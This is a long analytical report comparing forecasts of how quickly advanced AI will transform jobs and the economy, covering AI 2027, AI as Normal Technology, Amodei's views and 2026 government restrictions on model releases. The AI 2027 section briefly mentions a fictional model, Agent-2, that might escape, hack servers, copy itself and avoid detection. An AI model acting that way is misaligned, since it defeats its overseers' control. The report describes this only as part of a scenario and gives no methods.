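Chips serving customers cannot also run experiments. While AI helps only a little with research, selling access is usually the better use of chips, since the revenue pays for more of them. Once a model makes research several times faster, the balance shifts toward research, because each chip used there produces more progress. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability from AI improving AI), because they would rather use the resources to speed it up.

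The argument also requires research to speed up without much help from the rest of the economy. Sceptics, as Alexander describes them, think a shortage of computing power slows AI progress, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories slow automation. They expect a cycle lasting decades, in which AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to improve again.

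Kokotajlo and his colleagues reject the first bottleneck. According to Alexander, about half of the progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, which need no new factories. Testing an algorithm takes chips, but a researcher who thinks faster or chooses experiments better gets more out of the same chips. The group asked AI researchers how much having many AI assistants would help if computing power stayed fixed, and most said their work would go somewhat faster. That only modestly supports the group's forecast of reaching superintelligence in about a year. The forecast is that fast mostly because the group assumes each small gain brings the next one sooner.

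If the assumption holds, factories and regulations hardly matter until the research is done. Alexander pictures a data centre full of superintelligences in "a world which is otherwise unchanged".

### From Agent-2 to Agent-3-mini

The scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, leads its American rivals by three to nine months. The table follows the ending in which OpenBrain never slows down.

| Date in the scenario | Inside OpenBrain | What OpenBrain offers outsiders |
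|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress | Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding; algorithms improve 4 times faster | No change |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research; 10 times faster | No change |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 beats any person at AI research; 50 times faster | Agent-3-mini |
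| December 2027 | Agent-5, a superintelligence | Products that Agent-5 designed; direct access for senior officials only |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 | Agent-5 |

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. Its safety team has found that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The company also wants to use the model for research. The notes to the scenario add that further training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and that companies often take a few months to test a model before release anyway. About 200 employees, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

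In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By May the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent and wonder about an economic crisis, but they have "some breathing room before any job loss" because OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3 and has no plans to do so soon. By June most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, while a programmer at a bank still works with a model from 2026.

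This ends in July, when rival companies release models almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, while consultants who can fit AI into a business have more work than ever. In almost every white-collar profession, several startups promise to replace the old way of working.

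For programmers, the gap between AGI-like coding inside the company and a collapse in hiring outside it is only four months, even though the scenario describes Agent-3 in April as "kept in-house for the foreseeable future". The gap is longer for most other workers. The public learns about Agent-4 in October, from a leak to the New York Times that describes a system able to automate most white-collar jobs, but widespread job losses don't come until 2028. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer and releases a small superintelligent model in May 2028, a month after building the full version.

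AI 2027 treats it as plausible that the progress it describes for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, the six months between Agent-2 and the July release would become two and a half years. A company might keep its best model internal for six months, but it would need either a very large lead or unusually patient investors to do so for two and a half years. The case for a long period of purely internal use therefore depends heavily on the intelligence explosion being quick.

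### How superintelligence would get past the usual obstacles

In most forecasts of AI adoption, slightly better AI arrives in an economy that has already adjusted to slightly worse AI. Alexander asks instead what happens when full superintelligence arrives in an economy that has hardly adjusted at all. The insurer in the earlier example would still face all its obstacles to adoption, but Alexander argues that such a capable system would remove many of them itself.

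Alexander's historical model is Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, he writes, it was turning out a bomber an hour. He credits this to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. A superintelligence would supply the talent, he argues, and investors would supply the money, since few would turn down a share in it. Governments would help for fear of China, since half-hearted automation might bring 25% growth a year and full automation 50%. The AI would also be very persuasive. An AI company could buy factories, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

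The United States makes about a million cars a month, so in the scenario, converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Those robots would help build better factories, which would make better robots. In the ending without a slowdown, the new industry makes a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Much of it is in special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives the normal rules. Alexander thinks later factories could be built in a desert, but he expects the first ones to be existing car plants, probably around Detroit, with human workers and ordinary neighbours. A zone there might cover only a few blocks.

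AI 2027 guesses that the conversion would go about five times faster than the wartime one. To gauge how fast a robot economy could double in size, it uses the example of a modern car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars of about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons a year, and probably weighs well under a million tons. Overall growth in the scenario speeds up roughly thirtyfold, so an economy that now doubles every twenty years would double in about eight months.

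The weight comparison is weak evidence for this. Cars do not build car factories, and the calculation leaves out the mines, steelworks, power stations and chip plants needed to make cars. The paper partly allows for this by letting the robots draw on the human economy until they have their own mines, and it describes its estimate as very uncertain.

Alexander goes further and says he is sceptical of the one-year conversion, although he defers somewhat to Kokotajlo and the others because they "have done their homework" and he has only "vague heuristics". His doubts seem justified. Ford was producing the B-24, a bomber that another company had already designed and flown, whereas the robots would be new. Ford also had a single customer that wanted as many bombers as possible and could give it priority over competing users. Even so, Willow Run took three years. Cutting that to one year assumes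 that Ford was held back mainly by a lack of cleverness. If it was waiting for machine tools and trained workers, cleverer managers would have saved less time. In the scenario, AIs would telephone every supplier and direct every worker through a camera. That would help with coordination, but some delays would remain.

Willow Run is also an example about a factory, while an insurer's main obstacles, such as liability and regulation, are not physical. The scenario relies mostly on politics to overcome these, as officials come to trust the AI's advice and competition with China makes delay look dangerous. But some regulatory delays remain. In mid-2028, with a superintelligence available to the public, new medicines still move through the US drug regulator at a speed the scenario calls "excruciatingly slow", though faster than ever before.

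### What a late release postpones

Governments can react to a model that nobody can buy. In February 2027 of the scenario, China steals Agent-2, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain releases nothing new until July. By August, American officials have asked for plans to bomb Chinese data centres. Britain's AI institute knows little of this because OpenBrain had agreed to show it models before deployment but counted only external deployment, not internal use. Holding back a model therefore delays job losses but not the arms race, and may even hide the race from people who would object.

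Delaying release could also make the economic change more abrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that each quarter's new model can take over another tenth of an insurer's claims work. If the developer releases each model as soon as it is ready, the insurer can absorb much of the change by not replacing people who leave. After a year's delay, the insurer could suddenly automate four tenths of the work, and its competitors would face the same choice. Legislators would also have had a year less to see the effects and respond.

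How much this would affect the claims handlers depends on how quickly the insurer can reorganise. If that takes five years whether the model is released early or late, a late release delays the change but barely alters its pace. So the prediction of a sudden shock holds only if AI companies withhold their models and adoption has become fast by the time they release them.

### Internal use and release in 2026

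Early in the year, developers were holding back very little. In February the AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, a much smaller gap than OpenBrain's lead. A reader commented that the public now seemed to get the best coding models only about a month after the developers did, and one of the authors agreed. Both were giving their impressions, since neither could see inside the companies.

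In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of its hacking abilities, gave only about 40 outside organisations access. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared this to the withholding of Agent-2, while noting that Mythos could not do what Agent-2 could. The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic let some outsiders use Mythos, and its stated reason for limiting access was the risk of misuse, not a wish to save its chips for research. By June, Anthropic was offering the public Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

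A better test is whether companies withhold models once AI speeds up research as much as Agent-2 does. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, but withholds Agent-2, which makes it three times as fast. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress roughly doubles the pace of overall progress, as in Cotra's calculation. Lifland and colleagues' November estimate for Anthropic was close to that, at 1.7 times. Anthropic has therefore roughly reached the point at which OpenBrain stops releasing models, but it still sells new ones to the public. METR saw unreleased Anthropic models during its assessment, but these could have been in ordinary testing before launch.

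The government caused the longest interruptions to public access, against the companies' wishes. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a scheme for developers to volunteer unreleased models. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center calls this a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that in practice the controls forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market. They did not return until 1 July.

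Next, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that the restriction was the White House's idea. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

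These delays lasted 19 and 12 days, far too short to matter much for employment, but they matter as a precedent. The administration finished its framework in August without publishing it, and in October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, and that organisation opposes much of what the administration does, but Lee independently reached the same conclusion that this amounts to licensing. If approval ever took months, a developer would have a finished model it could not sell and chips with no customers to serve. It could well end up behaving like OpenBrain, even if it had wanted to release the model.

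### Whether competition forces an early release

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a company can gain by withholding. Alexander assumed that they would stay a year or two behind the leaders. Recent measurements put them closer:

- Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed by an average of four months on its general capabilities index.
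- In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The British government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen.

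With lags this short, a company that withheld a model for a year would find something similar available for free before the year ended. But the comparisons use models that companies have released, so open-weight models are further behind the companies' internal ones. The lag would also grow in an intelligence explosion. By June 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's overall progress is about five times faster than normal. An open-weight developer that started four months behind and kept to the normal pace would fall behind by another four months of normal progress each month, and would be 28 months behind after half a year.

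The need for revenue puts less pressure on OpenBrain to release its best model than it first appears. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing power in 2026 and earns $35 billion, so it already depends on investors, and it can keep selling Agent-1 while withholding Agent-2. Customers leave only when a rival offers them a better model. *AI 2027* accepts this, since OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in response to rivals' releases. But if rivals had been two months behind in January instead of six, OpenBrain would have had to respond in March. The leading companies might all keep their best models for research, and then none would put pressure on the others to release theirs. This arrangement would be fragile, because any company that had fallen behind in research could win many customers by releasing its best model.

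However, competition only forces a company to sell a model that is better than its rivals', which need not be its best. OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 for itself and releases a smaller, cheaper version that is good enough for employers to stop hiring programmers. A company could therefore stay well ahead in private while employers already had more capable AI than they knew how to use.

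## The view that adoption, not invention, sets the pace

A firm that cannot yet use the AI it already has gains little from a better model, whether or not the developer sells it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his regular co-author Sayash Kapoor based a general account of AI on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they do expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

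They don't expect research to stall. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, they wrote that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. On this view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their theory, so it is hard to test by watching AI companies. The relevant evidence is how long other organisations take to change.

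### Four stages at different speeds

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a new AI method to an economic effect into four stages. The examples in the third column are from a World Bank talk by Narayanan, which has the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and models | Large language models | Ideas, data and computing power |
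| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | AI code editors | Learning what each field needs |
| Early adoption | People and firms begin to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | Habits and learning |
| Adaptation | Organisations, norms and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Getting many people to change together |

Invention roughly matches what this report calls training, and adaptation matches the reorganisation of work. Kapoor and Narayanan treat innovation as a separate stage because they think AI researchers underrate it. Researchers often cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for models but not for products. For example, the systems that choose what people see on social media use general machine learning but also need about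 a million lines of ordinary code.

Adaptation is the slowest and least predictable stage. People change their habits slowly, and institutions may hardly change at all. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are enormous and obvious.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The main historical evidence comes from the economic historian Paul David. In the late 1980s, economists wondered why computers had not raised productivity. David (1990) pointed out in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that electricity had once posed the same puzzle. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's summary of the argument, *It took decades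 for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. The owner often had to stop the whole plant to change anything in one department.

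Many of the first factory owners to buy electric motors kept most of their shafts and belts. Under this system, called group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines through belts. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners often just added motors to the equipment they already had. This saved some energy, but work moved through the building in the same order and at much the same speed as before.

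The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts, an owner could build a light, single-storey factory and arrange the machines in the order the work required. Materials moved through faster, with less back-tracking, and one department could stop while the others carried on. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, finds that the whole shift from shafts to individual motors took place between 1880 and 1930 and let industry produce more from the same capital and labour.

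Productivity followed the rebuilding of factories much more closely than the invention of the motor. For about three decades, American manufacturers raised total factor productivity (output relative to capital and labour combined) by less than 1% a year, which compounds to at most 35% over thirty years. Between 1919 and 1929 they raised it by more than 5% a year, or 76% over the decade by one standard estimate, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most manufacturers had in common.

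Higher wages were another common factor. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. By the early 1920s, hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more from each worker just as new factories made it possible. David and Wright think this combination made the decade exceptional, so it would be wrong to credit the whole surge to motors.

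They also give reasons for the delay. Old steam-driven plants still worked, so scrapping them did not pay. Electricity stayed fairly expensive until after 1914–17, when regional utilities with large power stations replaced many small generators. Companies adopting AI face only weak versions of these problems. An insurer, for example, does not have to wait for a building to wear out, and its staff already have computers and an internet connection.

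Another cause of the delay applies better to AI. At first nobody knew how to lay out and manage an electric factory, and owners learned by experiment, one industry at a time. An insurer that gives each claims handler an AI assistant and changes nothing else is doing roughly what early factory owners did when they attached motors to the old shafts. It still has to learn how a claims department should work when a first decision costs almost nothing.

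Electrification is therefore good evidence that the big gains come from reorganising, but weaker evidence that reorganising must take forty years. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection, that gradual effects do not by themselves put AI in the same class as past technologies. David faced a similar objection about computers, and in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* he offered further evidence that computerisation resembled electrification. But even if he was right about computers, AI could help its customers redesign their own offices, which no earlier technology could do.

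### Reliability, caution and new work

Another reason Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly is that it often becomes good at a task before it becomes reliable. Suppose a system decides 98 of every 100 insurance claims correctly, but nobody can tell in advance which two it will get wrong. The insurer must either pay someone to check all 100 or accept the errors. If the system could flag ten doubtful claims that always included the two mistakes, the insurer would need to check only those ten. Most of the saving depends on the system's ability to flag its likely mistakes, which a test of average accuracy would not measure.

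Developers can't always close the gap in a laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better driving allowed more realistic journeys and those journeys produced better data. That process took more than two decades because, for safety, each round could be only slightly more ambitious than the last. Most office work is less dangerous than driving, but errors still cost money, and much of what experienced staff know is not written down. The two authors therefore expect developers to repeat the loop in each industry and, for complex work, sometimes in each organisation. Privacy rules and secrecy will limit how much one firm's AI can learn from another's.

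*Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on the essay, reports the objection that an AI that became superhuman at coding might pick up general skills, such as planning and keeping track of a long task, that let it learn other jobs with little feedback. People do something like this when they change careers. How far AI can do the same is one of the most important open questions in the dispute, because a system that could learn how a new office works in a week would not need decades of trial and error to become useful there.

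In fields where mistakes do serious harm, adoption has been slower still. In an earlier paper, the two authors and their colleagues collected about 50 cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their future, including their criminal risk or insurance risk. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The two authors attribute the lag largely to safety. One example they give is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having already spotted the sepsis.

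The sepsis tool is a good reason to be cautious about complex models. The survey of 50 uses is harder to interpret, because complex models may not predict people's futures much better than simple ones. If so, organisations kept the old methods because the new ones offered little benefit, and they might adopt a much more useful system faster. Regulation is a stronger reason to expect delay, because medical devices in America and high-risk AI in Europe must meet legal requirements however good they are.

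The remaining argument is about what people do once AI takes over their tasks. When a task becomes cheap to automate, its price falls, and people move to work that AI cannot yet do. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a growing share of that work to be controlling AI, which means deciding what it should do, monitoring it and auditing the results. The claims handler might spend her day on disputes and on checking samples of the AI's decisions. They argue that even if AI eventually does every task people do today, people could by then be earning their living from other tasks.

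theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that this assumes its conclusion. If AI can do anything a person can do, including managing other AIs, no tasks are left to move to, and theahura has yet to hear a reason why it could not. Developers could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. That method suits tasks which many people already do, but new tasks would come without recordings. People would keep an advantage there only as long as they learned new work faster than AI did, and the argument about moving to other tasks holds for just as long.

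### What an announcement of AGI would change

In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which some policymakers have used as a model for it. The bomb's builders knew they had succeeded because it exploded, and its use soon changed the course of a war. They think AGI will be different, because no particular level of capability will stand out when a company reaches it and the economy will look the same the next day.

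They go further and argue that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect. AGI matters because of its supposed effects, which depend on products, laws and organisations that do not exist when the company finishes the model. No laboratory can reproduce the complications of real work well enough to show in advance whether a model will have those effects. This argument is convincing for OpenAI's 2018 definition but less so for the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, since the company that built one would probably notice that it no longer needed its human researchers.

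If this view is right, a business has no reason to change its plans when AGI is announced, though it should still test each product on its own processes before relying on it. Governments should not treat a lead of a few months over China as decisive, because adoption takes decades and the country that uses AI better will gain more than the one that builds it first.

Events in 2026 support only part of this. The American government restricted access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June although no one had declared AGI, so the label seems to matter little. But what a company had built in its laboratory changed government policy within weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan partly explain this. They noted in May 2026 that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adapt, so their case for slow effects covers jobs and growth but not hacking. Businesses may also react to an announcement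 simply because they believe it.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Scott Alexander disputes six of the essay's theses in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Unlike the electric motor, AI can do some of the work of installing itself. At the insurer, an AGI could read the manuals, listen to calls to learn what the manuals leave out, connect itself to the old claims software and train the staff. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the most important limits lie outside the system, so no improvement to its design can remove them. In their experience, the parts of a job that AI speeds up are often not the ones that delay the result, because earlier technology has already sped up whatever was easy and regulation protects much of the rest.

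Their reply is stronger for some obstacles than for others. An AGI could not decide who pays when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, or make a regulator comfortable with a decision that no person has read. But it could do much of the programming and training, which take up most of the time and budget in many firms. The delay would then shrink to the time that lawyers, managers and regulators needed, which might be a few years in claims handling and much longer in surgery.

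AI also reaches people through networks and devices they already have, but the two authors reply that people don't necessarily use what is available to them. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. The authors accept that instant availability has removed one bottleneck, but think it has probably made adoption only slightly faster overall. They suggest that adoption feels much faster because people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, whereas buyers of early home computers had years to get used to the idea while prices fell.

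In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use reasoning, after which the use of reasoning reportedly rose dramatically. This supports the claim that products matter as much as models. But it fits poorly with a timescale of decades, because the barrier had lasted about a year and the developer removed it with a single update. The barriers that could take decades are those inside the customer's organisation, which the developer cannot remove with an update.

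The hardest objection is that a system able to do the handler's whole job could in principle take over her existing role. The insurer would then not have to redesign the job, as it must when an assistant does only half of her tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan say they are "extremely skeptical" that "drop-in replacements" of this kind would spare firms the work of evaluating AI and fitting it into their processes.

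Electrification supports this view less than it first seems to. The electric motor was a drop-in replacement for the steam engine, and it gained factory owners little because they saved only on power and still had to pay all their workers. An AI that replaced workers would save on wages too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an insurer spends $100 to handle a claim, including $70 on wages. An AI that did the whole job for $10 would save $60 on each claim even if the insurer changed nothing else. Redesigning the department would save more, but the insurer would not have to wait for that to cut jobs.

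The saving depends on the AI being reliable enough that nobody has to check its work. New employees need checking too, but firms have established ways of doing it, such as references, probation and a well-understood law of negligence, and they would have to develop equivalents for AI. I expect this to happen fastest in jobs like programming, where the customer can test the result, so whole-job systems would probably shorten the delay much more in some occupations than in others.

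### Recursive self-improvement

Kapoor and Narayanan have become more careful about recursive self-improvement. In the original essay, they said their argument for slow economic effects held no matter how fast AI methods improved. They expected AI's share of AI research to grow gradually, and they doubted that more research would produce proportionally more progress, because researchers crowd around popular ideas.

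The following month they admitted that they could be wrong about this and that recursive self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact", though they still expected widespread adoption to be slower. They called for early warning systems. In a footnote to the September guide they went further and wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 the condition was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

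These statements are compatible, but the later ones contain a larger concession. If slow adoption did not depend on how capable AI became, self-improvement would pose no particular threat to the theory. Treating self-improvement as a particular threat implies that some level of capability might overcome the barriers to adoption, which is close to what Alexander argues about superintelligence.

### What the two sides agreed in 2025

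In July 2025 members of both camps met at a workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise found none. Four months later Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

The central agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. Strong AGI means roughly "humans in the cloud", or systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Before then, all five writers expected that industries would hand over tasks gradually as they came to trust the systems, and that most people who lost a task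 to AI could move to another. The *AI 2027* side added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it matched the best people in many jobs well before it did so in nearly all of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in return that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. By definition, such a system would be better than people at switching to new tasks, so people could not keep ahead of it by moving to other work. They accepted that their view would then have failed or would no longer be useful.

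They do not expect that world, because they doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it depends on a system's surroundings as well as the system itself, and that developers can reach it only through long feedback from real use. If they are right, a company could not finish strong AGI and then keep it from the public for a year, as OpenBrain does with its best models, because most of the deployment would have to come first. *AI 2027* holds that automated research inside a company could be enough. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether strong AGI could exist before firms had spent years using its predecessors than about how firms would respond to it.

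In the statement, both sides also expected tests to be a poor guide to practical ability. All five thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

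One part of the agreement no longer holds. All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later the AI Futures Project gave AGI, by its own definition, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both sides still agree that AI will stay normal until strong AGI arrives, but one side may now expect that period to last little more than another year.

### Their position after the speed-up

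Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their main claim as evidence of faster progress has come in. In October 2026 Narayanan went on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) to discuss the case that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to be a guide. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

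Kapoor and colleagues now put recursive self-improvement, which the original essay barely discussed, first on their research agenda. They see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is compatible with the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, which concerned well-specified tasks. But the test dates from July, and its result may not hold for long at the current pace of progress, so they plan to repeat it regularly with newer models.

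They have also begun to look for ways to lower the barriers. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They complain that people who doubt AI will transform medicine usually stop there, without asking whether testing could become faster too, perhaps with more of it done by computer simulation. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. If reformers succeed, AI could spread faster than electricity did, so an estimate of "decades" depends partly on politics.

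## The view that adoption will be fast but not instant

Dario Amodei expects powerful AI about as soon as *AI 2027* forecast AGI, but he thinks it would take more than months to remake the economy, though not the decades that Kapoor and Narayanan predict. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI running in many copies, would exist within ten years, and he gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three. He expected the trillions of dollars in revenue to come later, perhaps after another one or two years. He thought the delay could be as long as five years, but doubted it would be.

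### Two exponentials

Amodei says that AI's capability grows exponentially and that its spread through the economy follows on a second fast exponential. He called this spread "much faster than any previous technology", but said it has limits. His evidence was Anthropic's own revenue, which rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. One company's revenue is an imperfect measure of how fast AI spreads, because some of its new customers may have come from rivals, and a small company can grow tenfold more easily than an industry.

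Amodei's main example of the limits is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A developer at a start-up can install it and start using it immediately. A developer at a large food company could use it just as well, but first the company's lawyers have to approve it, its security and compliance staff have to check it, and someone has to set up the accounts. A senior manager who does not follow AI closely has to decide that spending $50 million makes sense, then explain the decision to people two levels down. Those people plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers and train them. Amodei's illustrative figures come to nearly $17,000 per developer, and few companies would let a team spend that much without approval. He says start-ups adopt such tools many months before large companies do.

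After approval, someone has to change security permissions, and an old program that checks code before release may need rewriting. Amodei says Claude could do the rewriting, but a person still has to tell it to. This partly answers Alexander's argument that AI can install itself.

The speed of adoption also depends on how much customers want the product. Amodei says many large companies took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, and moved much faster than when Anthropic sold them only the API, which lets customers connect a model to their own software. But he does not think any product, even AGI, would be attractive enough to remove the delay. He guesses that AGI might let an AI company's revenue grow threefold to tenfold a year, even after reaching hundreds of billions of dollars.

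Amodei describes some of the same obstacles as Kapoor and Narayanan, but he expects them to last months, while they expect decades. This is partly because he mostly describes how a company gives its employees a new tool. At the insurer in the earlier example, legal and security reviews might delay the claims handler's AI assistant by a year, but they would not determine who is responsible for a wrongful refusal once the AI decides claims alone. Anthropic itself warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with such agents, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

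Amodei allows for slower cases. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public, and polio survives in remote places half a century after the vaccine. He regards polio as the extreme case and expects most adoption to be much easier. He expects robots to take a year or two longer.

### From 90% of the code to 90% less demand

Some of the confusion about how fast AI affects jobs comes from Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and many of its customers. As he recalled it, the prediction was not limited to certain companies, so it was only partly right. He also said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer engineers, and he set out the steps between the two claims.

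| Step | What is left for engineers |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines of code | Writing the rest, and all the work around the code |
| AI writes all the code | Deciding what to build, setting up computers, testing, writing documents |
| AI does 90% of all their present tasks, from start to finish | The remaining tenth |
| AI does all their present tasks | New, higher-level work, such as managing AI |
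| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | A tenth of the jobs |

Each step affects jobs differently. Suppose an engineer spends a third of her week writing code. If AI instantly writes 90% of it, she saves 30% of her time and can produce at most 1.4 times as much. She still has to follow the code closely enough to write the remaining tenth. Once AI writes all of it, she can leave it to work alone, which is why Amodei thinks the last 10% makes a big difference to productivity. At the third step, AI does 90% of all her work, so she can produce up to ten times as much.

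The last step depends on how much software customers want, as well as on AI. If each engineer produces ten times as much and customers want ten times as much software, companies need as many engineers as before. If customers want only twice as much, companies need 80% fewer. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only if customers want no more software than they do now, or if AI also takes over the new work. Amodei thinks demand will eventually fall by 90%.

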